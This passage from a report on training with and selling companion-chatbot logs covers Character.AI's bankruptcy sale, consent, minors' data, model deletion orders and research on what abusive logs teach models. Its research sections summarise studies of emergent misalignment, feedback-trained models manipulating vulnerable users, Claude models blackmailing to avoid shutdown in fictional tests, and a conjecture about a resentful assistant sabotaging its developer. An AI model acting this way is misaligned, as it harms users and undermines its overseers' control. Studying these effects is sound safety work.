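Users consent to the terms in force at the time, so a company needs to store those terms with each log. Kentucky has sued Character.AI partly for "retroactively repurposing user data" to fine-tune its model, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*. The state also accuses the company of concealing how it collected and used children's data. These are allegations, but any company that reuses old logs for a new purpose runs the same risk. Someone who agreed in 2023 to let a company store his chats so that his companion would remember him did not agree to let it train a later model on them.

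Companions can also contradict the terms. When users asked Character.AI's chatbot whether it would share their conversations, it answered "Not without your explicit permission", according to a US Justice Department filing that Smalley quotes. A "therapist" character made a similar promise to testers from two consumer groups. If a companion promised confidentiality, the company should treat the conversation as one that the user did not release for training, whatever the settings show. The company could reply that a character's words are fiction and that only the written policy counts, but that is a weak answer when a user has asked the product a plain question about itself and received a reply.

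For companion logs in general, opt-in is a better rule than opt-out. To opt out, a user has to remember what he typed, often when he was upset or aroused, and then find the right setting. With opt-in, fewer people will take part, and those who do may be the least abusive, but fine-tuning doesn't need everyone's logs. If 10% of a million users agreed, the company would still have conversations from 100,000 people, and it could weight them or seek out rarer kinds.

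European law requires a legal basis for handling personal data, such as consent or a "legitimate interest". In 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for processing users' data, had given them an inadequate privacy notice and had no working age check, although it claimed to exclude minors. A company can therefore be in breach for failing to identify a legal basis, even before regulators examine how it trains its models. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model, so the fine did not settle whether a companion's maker may train on intimate chats.

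### Whether the user is a minor

More than 2.1 million of Character.AI's 21 million US accounts are registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General. The same office notes that federal law requires a company to get verified parental consent before sharing the personal data of a child under 13. Protection for teenagers from 13 to 17 is weaker and varies by state, but their sexual or violent messages are at least as sensitive as an adult's. A company should not train on or sell any logs from users under 18.

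A rule based on registered age will miss many minors. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in 2025. That gave teenagers a reason to claim to be older, and Kentucky alleges that the platform has no meaningful age verification. If one in twenty of the roughly 18.9 million US accounts registered to adults belonged to a minor, the rule would miss about 945,000 minors' accounts.

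Checking only a user's current age leaves another gap. A user who was 15 in 2023 is an adult in 2026, but the account still holds what they wrote at 15, and a company that checks only current age will clear those messages for use. The relevant age is the user's age when they wrote each message.

Any serious sign that a user is a child, such as a reference to ninth-grade homework, should be enough to exclude the log from training. A company that wrongly excludes an adult's log loses one training example among millions, but wrongly including a child's may break the law and spread a record the child can't take back. The company should not lock the account on that evidence alone, because adults write about school too.

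### Sensitive facts and other people

European data protection law treats information about health and sex life as a special category, for which a company generally needs explicit consent. A setting that is on by default does not meet that standard. In the Character.AI case, the Justice Department's bankruptcy office singled out health and demographic data, minors' data and "any information users would reasonably expect to be private", which would cover most of what people tell a companion.

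Logs that mention a third person are harder to deal with, because the user can't consent on that person's behalf. Scatter Lab faced this problem when it built its chatbot Lee Luda from private messages that users had given to another of its apps, since every message involved another person. In a companion log, the third person may have written nothing. An ex-wife, for example, may appear only in her former husband's description, which may be false.

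If a user mentions his manager's name once, a program can replace it and leave little about the manager in the log. But if he has spent a year making his companion act like his ex-wife, the log will still reveal a lot about her after her name is replaced. The company should leave such conversations out altogether instead of relying on software to clean them.

These exclusions would remove conversations from which a companion could learn to handle cruelty and distress, but the company can get examples in other ways. It can ask adults to donate particular conversations, show them what it would remove, and pay them. It can also hire people to write examples. Neither source would match real abuse perfectly, and the company would have to test whether the difference mattered.

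### How long to keep a log

A company should keep separate copies of a conversation with separate retention limits, because a user may want his companion to remember him for years, while a safety team may need the conversation for weeks. The user's own history can last until he deletes it, in storage that staff and training systems can't normally reach. A copy for safety checks and appeals might last 90 days, or until an appeal ends. The company should keep a training copy only if the user has opted in, and should record every model trained on it.

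Safety can be a reason to keep logs longer. Anthropic's 2025 terms allowed it to keep flagged chats for up to two years, even if the user had refused training, and the safety classifier's scores for up to seven. A company has good reasons to keep records of serious threats. But if it applied the same rule to insults, it would keep the most embarrassing conversations longest, including those its classifier had flagged by mistake. For research, it could keep a count of abusive messages and delete their text.

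Deletion also protects users in a way that a promise can't, because no buyer can receive a log that the company has already destroyed. Character.AI told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", and is now transferring their chats in a bankruptcy sale, which may or may not break that promise.

### Whether a log can pass to another owner

The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called Character.AI's privacy policy "ambiguous". Alongside the promise not to sell, the policy lets the company transfer personal information if someone buys the business. Smalley reports that the company updated the policy on July 1, 2026, while it was looking for a buyer. The office asked the company to document what earlier versions had disclosed and whether it had properly told users about the changes.

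Under US law, when a bankrupt company wants to sell personal information in a way its privacy policy doesn't allow, the court must order the appointment of an independent expert, called a consumer privacy ombudsman, to advise the judge. The ombudsman in this case, Lucy L. Thomson, took up the role on November 18. She can recommend conditions, but Judge Brendan Shannon decides whether to impose them.

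In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set out nine conditions for anyone acquiring Character.AI's platform and its data. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the template contract the company then offered to bidders contained none of them.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, the first bidder for the platform, was formed on November 13, one day before Character.AI chose its $10 million offer as the opening bid. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, examined the contract the two companies signed on November 16. The contract included statements by Character.AI about users' consent, age checks and minors, but these expired when the sale closed. It also required a court order that would transfer the chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties".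 The buyer made no commitment about privacy or safety after the transfer.

Forty-two attorneys general objected in late November, asking Judge Shannon to reject the terms and to leave children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale. According to Jones, they also asked him to exclude models trained on such data. They complained that the buyer could ignore deletion requests and could resell the chats without telling users, the states or the court. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports a similar warning from the Consumer Federation of America that advertising firms and data brokers could exploit the conversations.

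On November 24 the judge accepted Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder, on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) names the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The auction followed a week later. On December 2 Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026). Disney won a separate licence to some of Character.AI's technology for $20 million.

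In the same announcement, Character.AI answered its critics by saying that the deal was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer", because Smirks and Pangs would keep the platform running and users needed their accounts, characters and chat histories to continue without interruption. It also said that the accounts of users under 18, and their associated data, would not transfer.

The first part of the reply is somewhat persuasive. Much of what users value in a companion is its memory, which they would lose if the buyer received the app without the chats. Closing the platform would be worse for many of them. But the buyer's current reason for wanting the logs doesn't limit how it may use them later. Saubestre told Smalley that a buyer would remain bound by the old privacy policy until users agreed to a change, but the attorneys general concluded that these sale terms would free the buyer from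 it. Saubestre was speaking in October, before the parties had signed a contract, so the contract is a better guide to what the buyer may do, unless the judge writes the old promises into his order.

The argument about continuity also applies only to people who still use the app, since those who have stopped would lose little if their chats were not transferred. Character.AI had 12 million monthly active users worldwide, according to the Justice Department filing. Even if all of them were American adults with one account each, 6.9 million of the 18.9 million adult US accounts would have been idle that month.

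A fairer transfer would give the buyer each user's history only when that user next logs in and agrees. Regular users would see one extra screen. An independent custodian could hold the remaining logs for six months, send reminders and then delete them. The buyer would receive fewer logs, but it says it wants to run a companion app, and it doesn't need the logs of people who never return to do that.

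The promise about minors is an important concession, since the company's earlier plan included selling children's data, according to Novara Media's *Chatbot Firm Linked to Teen Suicide Wants to Sell Private Chats* (2026). The announcement doesn't explain how Character.AI will find minors who gave a false age, or what will happen to chats that today's adults wrote as children. The sale also includes the AI models, with whatever they learned from minors.

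States obtained safeguards for customers when the genetic testing company 23andMe was sold in 2025. The company had about 13 million customers, according to *In re 23andMe Holding Co* (US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri). The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that the states wanted each customer's express consent, which the company called impractical. Several states eventually agreed not to oppose a sale to a non-profit run by the company's co-founder in return for safeguards, including a permanent right for customers to delete their genetic data. A right to delete is less useful to an ex-wife whom a user describes in a companion log, because she has no account and doesn't know there is anything to delete.

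Other companies may want logs only to train models. Smalley mentions that Google offered the defunct Spirit Airlines $10 million for employees' personal data to train models. Nothing suggests that Smirks and Pangs plans this, but a later owner might. The terms of any sale should therefore require the buyer, and any later buyer, to honor each user's choice about training.

*Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026), the newest report, dated December 6, adds that a fund managed by Octave owns Smirks and Pangs outright. The sale still needs approval from Judge Shannon, who is due to hear the matter on December 7 and 8. The company expects to complete the deal around December 31. If it falls through, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform.

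### When a company has to destroy the model

Leaving a log out of a sale doesn't undo training that has already happened. Regulators' strongest remedy is a model deletion order, a legal order to destroy a model because a company built it with unlawfully obtained data. Jones describes two from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), both of which the attorneys general cite:

- **Everalbum (2021).** This photo app used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC accused it of misleading them about the feature and of keeping the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The order required the company to destroy models and algorithms built with the biometric information it had collected through the app.
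- **WW International and Kurbo (2022).** WW, formerly Weight Watchers, ran a weight-loss app for children called Kurbo. It had to destroy specified children's data and any models or algorithms built with personal information that Kurbo had collected from under-13s.

Such an order changes a company's incentives. If the worst penalty were deleting the data, a company could train on children's chats, delete them when caught and keep the benefit.

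It can also destroy more than the offending data. Suppose a company trains model A on logs from adults who agreed. It makes model B by training A further on a mixture that includes children's chats, and then makes model C by improving B. An order to delete every model built with the children's data would cover B and C but not A. If the company has no record of what went into A, it may be unable to save that model either. Jones reports that Character.AI told its proposed buyer it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. Someone would have to check those records before Judge Shannon could decide which models may be sold.

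The two FTC orders are useful comparisons, but they don't oblige the judge to do the same. Both companies settled, so no court tested whether the FTC could have forced them to destroy their models. Nor has any court found that Character.AI trained its models on unlawfully obtained chats. The judge could still keep the disputed models out of the sale until someone has determined whether it did, which is roughly what Jones proposes. Waiting would have a drawback, because the company is losing money and the app can't run without a model.

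In Europe, the main guidance is Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities. The Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Data protection law still applies to the model itself unless the developer can show that people are very unlikely to be able to extract that data by attacking the model or asking it questions.

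The Board also said that when a developer has trained a model unlawfully, authorities can fine the company, order changes, or require it to erase part of the dataset. If that isn't enough, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. A company that takes over someone else's model should make its own appropriate check of whether the developer trained it lawfully. The buyer of a European companion app therefore can't assume that the seller's mistakes won't affect it. But if the model really is anonymous, the unlawful training shouldn't make its later use unlawful.

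One more insulting conversation adds almost nothing to a large training corpus, but a batch of them from children or about identifiable ex-partners could put the whole model at risk. A company should exclude doubtful logs before training, because removing their influence afterwards is much harder.

### Five sample logs

These decisions follow the rules proposed above, which in some places are stricter than the law. Local law may still require a company to preserve a log, for example as evidence of a crime.

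| Log | Keep it? | Train on it? | Pass it to a new owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel, an adult who opted in to training, calls Mia useless for getting his manager's name wrong | Yes, in his own history until he deletes it | Yes, after replacing the manager's name | Yes, if he agrees when he next logs in |
| A man who never touched the training switch gives his companion his ex-wife's name and photograph and degrades it every night | For 90 days as a safety copy; delete the photograph from his history | No, because neither of them agreed and the log is a portrait of her | No |
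| A survivor rehearses confronting the man who beat her | Yes, for as long as she wants, where staff can't normally read it | Only if she offers this conversation specifically and nothing left in it could identify him | Only if she asks to take it with her |
| A user registered as 19 sexually insults a companion and mentions turning 15 next month | Restrict access and delete it once any safety check is over | No; if a model has already learned from it, record which one | No |
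| An adult wrote a violent prison story in 2023, before the terms mentioned training | Yes, in the user's own history, with any abuse flag removed | Only if the user agrees now | Yes, if the user agrees at the next login |

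## What abusive logs do to a model trained on them

Suppose a log has passed every check so far because the user is an adult who opted in to training and the text identifies nobody else. In it, the user writes "you're worthless" and the companion answers "I'm sorry, I deserve that". No published experiment appears to have trained a model on conversations like this and measured the result. The best evidence comes from the mathematics of training, the failures of two earlier chatbots, and experiments with other kinds of bad text.

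### One exchange, three kinds of training

The pretraining formula given earlier also covers fine-tuning and a simple form of preference training once each piece of text has a weight, wₜ:

L(θ) = −Σ wₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p_θ is the probability that a model with adjustable numbers θ gives to the piece xₜ, given the pieces before it. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss L, which makes text with a positive weight more probable and text with a negative weight less probable. A weight of zero masks the text, meaning that it doesn't count toward the loss.

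| Kind of training | Weight on "you're worthless" | Weight on "I'm sorry, I deserve that" | What the model practises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 | 1 | Insulting, and submitting to insults |
| Fine-tuning with loss masking | 0 | 1 | Submitting to insults |
| Preference training | 0 | Positive if the reply earns more reward than average, negative if it earns less | Whichever reply earns more |

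A model pretrained on abusive logs learns to write both the user's abuse and the companion's replies. Later training usually limits it to the companion's side of the conversation, but it can still write abuse, for example when a user asks the companion to play a cruel boss.

Loss masking on the user's messages doesn't stop the model from learning to answer "you're worthless" with "I'm sorry, I deserve that". If the company's main worry is a companion that grovels, the companion's replies are the part to mask.

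The effect of training also depends on which model wrote the replies. Training a model on a random sample of its own replies leaves its habits roughly the same on average, because the sample reflects those habits. Habits shift when the replies come from a different model or when someone selects among them. Chu and colleagues' screenshots suggest that companions played along with about 45% of harassment in 2022 and 2023. If a newer companion did so only 10% of the time, training it on those old logs would raise its rate towards 45%.

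### When long conversations earn a reward

Preference training selects replies by design. Suppose the reward is the number of messages the user sends after the reply, and 100 users insult the companion. Ninety of them do it once, in irritation. They send 10 more messages on average if the companion submits and 11 if it objects. The other ten abuse it habitually, and send 40 more messages if it submits but only 5 if it objects. The average rewards are

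submitting: (90 × 10 + 10 × 40) / 100 = 13

objecting: (90 × 11 + 10 × 5) / 100 = 10.4.

If the companion gives each reply half the time, the average is 11.7. Submission gets a weight of +1.3 and objection −1.3, so training makes the companion more submissive towards everyone, even though nine users in ten stayed longer after an objection. A model that could tell the two groups apart would average still higher, at 13.9, by objecting to the ninety users and submitting to the ten.

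Developers have rewarded models for engagement in several ways. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes rewards based on conversation length and on the number of words in the user's answer. Under the second, a model's reply earns a higher reward if it provokes a long tirade.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained on signals from users of the companion app Chai. The model scored possible replies so that the app could reject the low-scoring ones. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. This method left the chatbot model unchanged, but the researchers planned to use the scores to fine-tune the chatbot as well.

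Meta has gone further with the AI characters it offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the model behind them, which Meta refined partly with real users' conversations. Seven of the eight versions tested on the public increased engagement, and engagement depth rose by up to 19.4%. The main reward came from trained annotators' comparisons of replies. But Meta also selected replies for fine-tuning by predicting whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would send another message within ten minutes.

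A user who sends a second insult within ten minutes has continued the conversation. Meta filters the traffic for safety and privacy before training, which may remove much of the abuse, and Nie and colleagues treat behavioural signals as too noisy to be the main reward. But their annotators check every reply for "false refusal", and could easily put an objection to an insult in that category.

We don't know whether abusive users stay longer when a companion submits. The closest evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which analyzes real and often very long conversations. On average, the rest of a conversation was more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience, and more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. A companion that pleads for affection may send both kinds of message. These are correlations,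 and people who were already absorbed in a conversation may have prompted such messages.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model learns from users' approval. They took a version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already had safety training and trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage them.

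It did so even when only 2% of the users rewarded encouragement. The model identified those users from clues in their background, such as signs that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and gave everyone else proper advice. In the example above, a model likewise gets the most reward by submitting only to habitual abusers. A companion that remembers its users would have plenty of such clues.

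Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. The experiment used a small model, and another language model played the users, none of whom abused the chatbot. The experiment is still the closest match to preference training on companion logs, because the harm comes from users approving of harmful replies.

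A chatbot's submissiveness might also lead to more abuse, and so to more abusive logs. In the public conversations that Zeng and colleagues analysed, a hostile message followed 3.16% of the chatbot's apologies but only 1.66% of its other replies. This was partly because some users were already hostile. After adjusting for that and other factors, the odds of a hostile message were still 1.25 or 1.64 times as high after an apology, depending on the measure of hostility. In a small sample of apologies, more than half offered no remedy for what had gone wrong.

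Apologies are associated with hostility in the data, but they may not cause it. If they do, a model trained to grovel would attract more insults, and its maker would have more groveling replies to train the next model on. The data come from people who were testing general chatbots in 2023, and the models that apologised more often received less hostility overall. Apologising without fixing the problem may be what irritates people.

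### Tay and Luda

People usually cite two chatbots as warnings about what users' words can do to an AI, but the two failed for different reasons. Microsoft released the first, Tay, on Twitter on March 23, 2016, for Americans aged 18 to 24. Its website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within 24 hours Tay was posting racist and sexist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline.

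Some of Tay's offensive posts involved no learning, because users could tell it to repeat a sentence and it would. The same trick would work on a chatbot that had never trained on conversations, and a company can prevent it by removing the function. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* adds that Tay began by parroting users and ended up generating offensive posts of its own. Those later posts are better evidence that Tay had learned from live users, but a chatbot can also produce such posts by imitating the conversation it is in, without any lasting change to the model.

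Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) blamed Tay's posts on a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability the company had overlooked. It did not identify the vulnerability, so nobody outside Microsoft can tell how much Tay learned. One post on March 24 read "i love feminism now", which is more consistent with a chatbot echoing whoever was talking to it than with one that had acquired settled views. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online on March 30 while testing it, and it posted about drugs.

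Tay shows the danger of letting strangers change a public chatbot within hours, with no one checking their input. A company that collects logs for months before training a new model has time to examine them. But the delay doesn't help if the company selects logs by a signal that abusive users can dominate, such as conversation length.

Scatter Lab released the second chatbot, Lee Luda, in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student, and it attracted more than 750,000 users in under a month. The Korea Times (2021) reported that Luda soon began giving out names, addresses and bank account numbers. These came from the private messages in its corpus, which people had submitted to get dating advice without knowing that Scatter Lab would use them to build a chatbot.

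Scatter Lab used about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* reports that South Korea's privacy regulator fined the company 103.3 million won in April 2021 for eight violations. In June 2025 a Seoul court rejected the company's argument that it had disguised people's identities well enough and awarded users up to 400,000 won each, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The decision is now under appeal.

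Luda's disclosures came from training on messages people had written to someone they trusted, and didn't depend on anybody insulting it. Most companion logs, including affectionate ones, contain the same kind of messages. If a company removed every insult from its logs and trained on the rest, it would guard against a repeat of Tay, but its model could still make disclosures like Luda's.

### Toxic text in pretraining

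Developers often remove toxic text before pretraining because they expect a model to imitate its training data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that including some toxic text in pretraining can make toxicity easier to remove from the model later. They pretrained versions of a small open model, OLMo-1B, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They raised the 4chan share from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained each version twice.

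They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity as the model writes. The table shows how toxic the models' writing was on one set of test prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method used after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
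| An instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Preference training | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained without it at first, but less toxic after every treatment. The benefit was small for fine-tuning and large for preference training and steering. Strong steering also made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, while weak steering made it only slightly worse. The advantage under steering began to shrink when 4chan data made up more than 10% of the training data.

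Li and colleagues explain that a model trained on little toxic text may represent toxicity as part of other, unrelated concepts, so that suppressing toxicity damages those concepts too. More examples let the model represent toxicity separately. As evidence, they found that simple classifiers could detect toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 4chan text than from that of the model trained without it. One weakness of the experiment is that the models trained with 4chan text were trained on more text in total, because the researchers added the posts without removing anything.

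A companion needs to recognise abuse to respond well to it, so the 4chan experiment is a good reason not to assume that every insult must be removed from a pretraining corpus. But 4chan posts are mostly strangers' remarks with no AI replying, whereas a companion log pairs the abuse with an answer, and the experiment didn't measure whether a model submits to insults. It also doesn't support fine-tuning a companion on groveling replies, because the 4chan text was added during pretraining and the treatments that followed pushed the model away from toxicity.

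### Narrow examples with broad effects

Fine-tuning needs far fewer examples, and its effects can spread well beyond the subject of those examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The model then behaved badly on questions unrelated to code. Models trained this way have expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

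The follow-up reproduced the effect and found it was stronger with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice. This matters for companion logs because a reader would spot insults immediately but might miss a polite reply that accepts them.

Later studies differ on how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated it in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23.1 percentage points on one test, but found it uncommon among open models from four families, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four models it tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models).

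The studies may disagree partly because they measured the effect differently. The first counted it as consistent only if it was statistically significant in two separate training runs, while the second compared average scores on eight open-ended questions. The second also included no small models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect varies between questions even within one model, and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning can help predict which answers will go wrong. A company can't tell from these results whether its own model will be affected.

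Datasets of insecure code or bad medical advice train a model to harm the person who asked, whereas companion logs train it to give an abusive user what he wants, with replies like "I'm sorry, I deserve that." The closest parallel to those datasets would be if a developer forgot to mask the users' messages and so trained the companion to produce thousands of insults itself. If the messages are masked, the question is what submissive replies teach the model besides submission.

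*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns from pretraining to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this account, training on a reply makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. Someone who slips flaws into a customer's code is probably malicious or careless in other ways, so a model trained on such code becomes more like that person in general. There is some evidence for this inside the models themselves. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that personality traits correspond to directions in a model's internal activity, and that fine-tuning can shift a model along them.

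Someone who answers "you're worthless" with "I'm sorry, I deserve that" might lack self-respect, be afraid, or be placating a person he secretly resents. If training on such replies makes a companion more like any of these characters, it could also affect users who never insult it. A companion that placates people might tell a user he was right in a quarrel with his girlfriend, or agree that he should stop taking his medication. These effects would be more serious than apologising too much, but nobody has tested whether training on submission to insults causes them.

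The same account implies that context can change what a model learns from a reply. When researchers rewrote the coding requests to ask explicitly for insecure code, training on the same answers no longer made the model broadly misaligned, since writing flawed code on request is only following instructions. By the same reasoning, when a companion plays a prisoner who begs, its lines are examples of acting, provided the log still contains the message that set up the story. If a company cuts long conversations into short pieces and loses that message, the same lines become examples of a companion that begs when a user threatens it.

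Diluting bad examples with good ones may only hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained models on insecure code mixed with examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. One model, DeepSeek-V3.1, seemed well behaved in standard tests whatever the proportion of insecure code. But it misbehaved when the researchers added an instruction that set up a coding task, and did so more often when insecure code made up more of its training data. A companion trained on mostly friendly logs might likewise seem fine until a user's message resembles the abuse in them.

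A company also can't rely on staff to foresee problems by reading the data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to build 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but produce one of eight unwanted behaviours, such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who tried to predict what a dataset would do were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading AI model was right 86% of the time on the same datasets. Because the team searched for surprising cases, the collection is weak evidence of how often real data has side effects. But Ye and colleagues do cite a case from practice, in which a business-skills dataset made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

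### Whether models learn how people treated earlier ones

Some people who build AI systems now take seriously the 2022 Reddit joke about what future AIs would think of old chat histories. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, argued in a 2025 Q&A that future versions of Claude learn from how people talked about and treated past ones, according to TeamDay's summary, *Amanda Askell on Claude's Psychology and Model Welfare*.

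A model pretrained on posts about abusing Replika can almost certainly learn that some people abuse chatbots, just as it learns other facts. It will also learn that many people disapprove, because the articles that made the abuse widely known condemned it.

There is also good evidence that models come to behave like the AIs described in their training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on the main set of questions. Removing most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Adding invented documents about AIs that behaved badly raised it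 to 51%, and adding documents about AIs that behaved well lowered it to 9%.

The good examples had a much larger and more reliable effect than the bad ones. On a second set of questions, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the good examples lowered the rate of misaligned actions from 40% to 6%, while the bad ones made no difference. After all the models were trained further to be helpful and safe, the model trained on the good examples still chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on the bad examples ended up better behaved than the ordinary one, although other ways of adding the bad documents left a lasting increase in misaligned actions.

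*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results at Anthropic. Claude models had sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests, for example to avoid being shut down. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories about AIs behaving admirably cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on the AI behavior it learned to predict from its pretraining text.

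One of their findings may be especially relevant to companions. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a test scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. Companies often build companions by giving a general model a new name and persona. If that change weakens the effect of safety training, a companion called Mia might act more like the AI girlfriends described in its pretraining text, including in how it responds to abuse. No one appears to have tested this.

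The documents in these experiments described what AIs did. A log of a user degrading a companion contains both the user's treatment of the companion and the companion's response. The experiments suggest that the response could affect a model trained on the log, but they don't show that the treatment would have any effect of its own.

Marks and colleagues suggest that if a model represents the assistant as a human-like character who believes people have mistreated it, the model might also represent the assistant as resentful and then sabotage its developer. They recommend treating the assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does. Their suggestion about resentment is a conjecture about how a model would continue a story, and the same text could just as well produce a forgiving or frightened character. It would be a poor basis for telling Daniel that insulting Mia makes future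 AI dangerous.

The effect also depends on the amount of text. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the invented documents made up about 1% of the training text, or 5.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Matching that share would take 5.5 million abusive conversations of 1,000 tokens each, and many more for today's leading models, which are trained on much more text. One person's Reddit posts are therefore very unlikely to affect a model. A company that fine-tunes a companion on its own logs has much more influence, since 6,000 examples were enough to change GPT-4o.

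An experiment could separate the effect of how users treat an AI from the effect of how the AI responds. Researchers would write four sets of documents, one for each combination of cruel or kind users and an AI that either grovels or responds with calm self-respect. They would train one model on each set and compare how the models behave. If only the AI's responses made a difference, a company could concentrate on the companion's side of its logs. If cruelty made a difference even when the AI responded well, that would be the first direct evidence that treatment itself affects the model. The researchers wouldn't need to pretrain each model from scratch, because Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of good examples by adding them only in the last tenth of training.

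### Memorized personal details

A model can also memorize parts of a log and reproduce them for a stranger. Training makes the model more likely to produce the exact words in its examples, including names and addresses, and it is more likely to memorize details that recur. A man who spends every night degrading a companion modelled on his ex-wife may repeat her name, workplace and habits hundreds of times.

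Luda is the best-known case of a chatbot disclosing such details, but its model may not have memorized them. A chatbot that takes replies from a database of old messages can give out an address that its model never memorized. *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* (Koo) reports that Scatter Lab said it would destroy both Luda's database and its deep-learning model. Deleting the database would stop leaks from stored messages, but it wouldn't remove anything the model had learned.

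Loss masking gives some protection, because the model isn't trained to predict the user's messages, where most personal details first appear. But companions are designed to remember their users and often repeat these details. If Mia answers, "I'm sorry I got Karen's name wrong, I know she's been awful to you since the Leeds job", the reply contains the manager's name and the job, and the model learns to predict them.

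## Preparing the logs and testing the trained model

A company that may lawfully train on a log still has to keep the model from memorising details about Daniel's manager or learning to grovel. It needs to strip out identifying details, sort the conversations, choose a treatment for each kind, train the model, test it, and record what went into it. Before training starts, the company should write down which test results would stop a release, because it will be tempted to explain away a bad result once the model exists.

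### Stripping identifying details

The obvious way to protect Daniel's manager is to delete her name from the messages he typed. If the company does only that, it may make a leak more likely. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, planted invented four-digit codes in fine-tuning data for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and masked the loss on the user's side. They then hid each code and measured how highly the model ranked it among all 10,000 possibilities:

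exposure = log₂ 10,000 − log₂ (rank of the true code)

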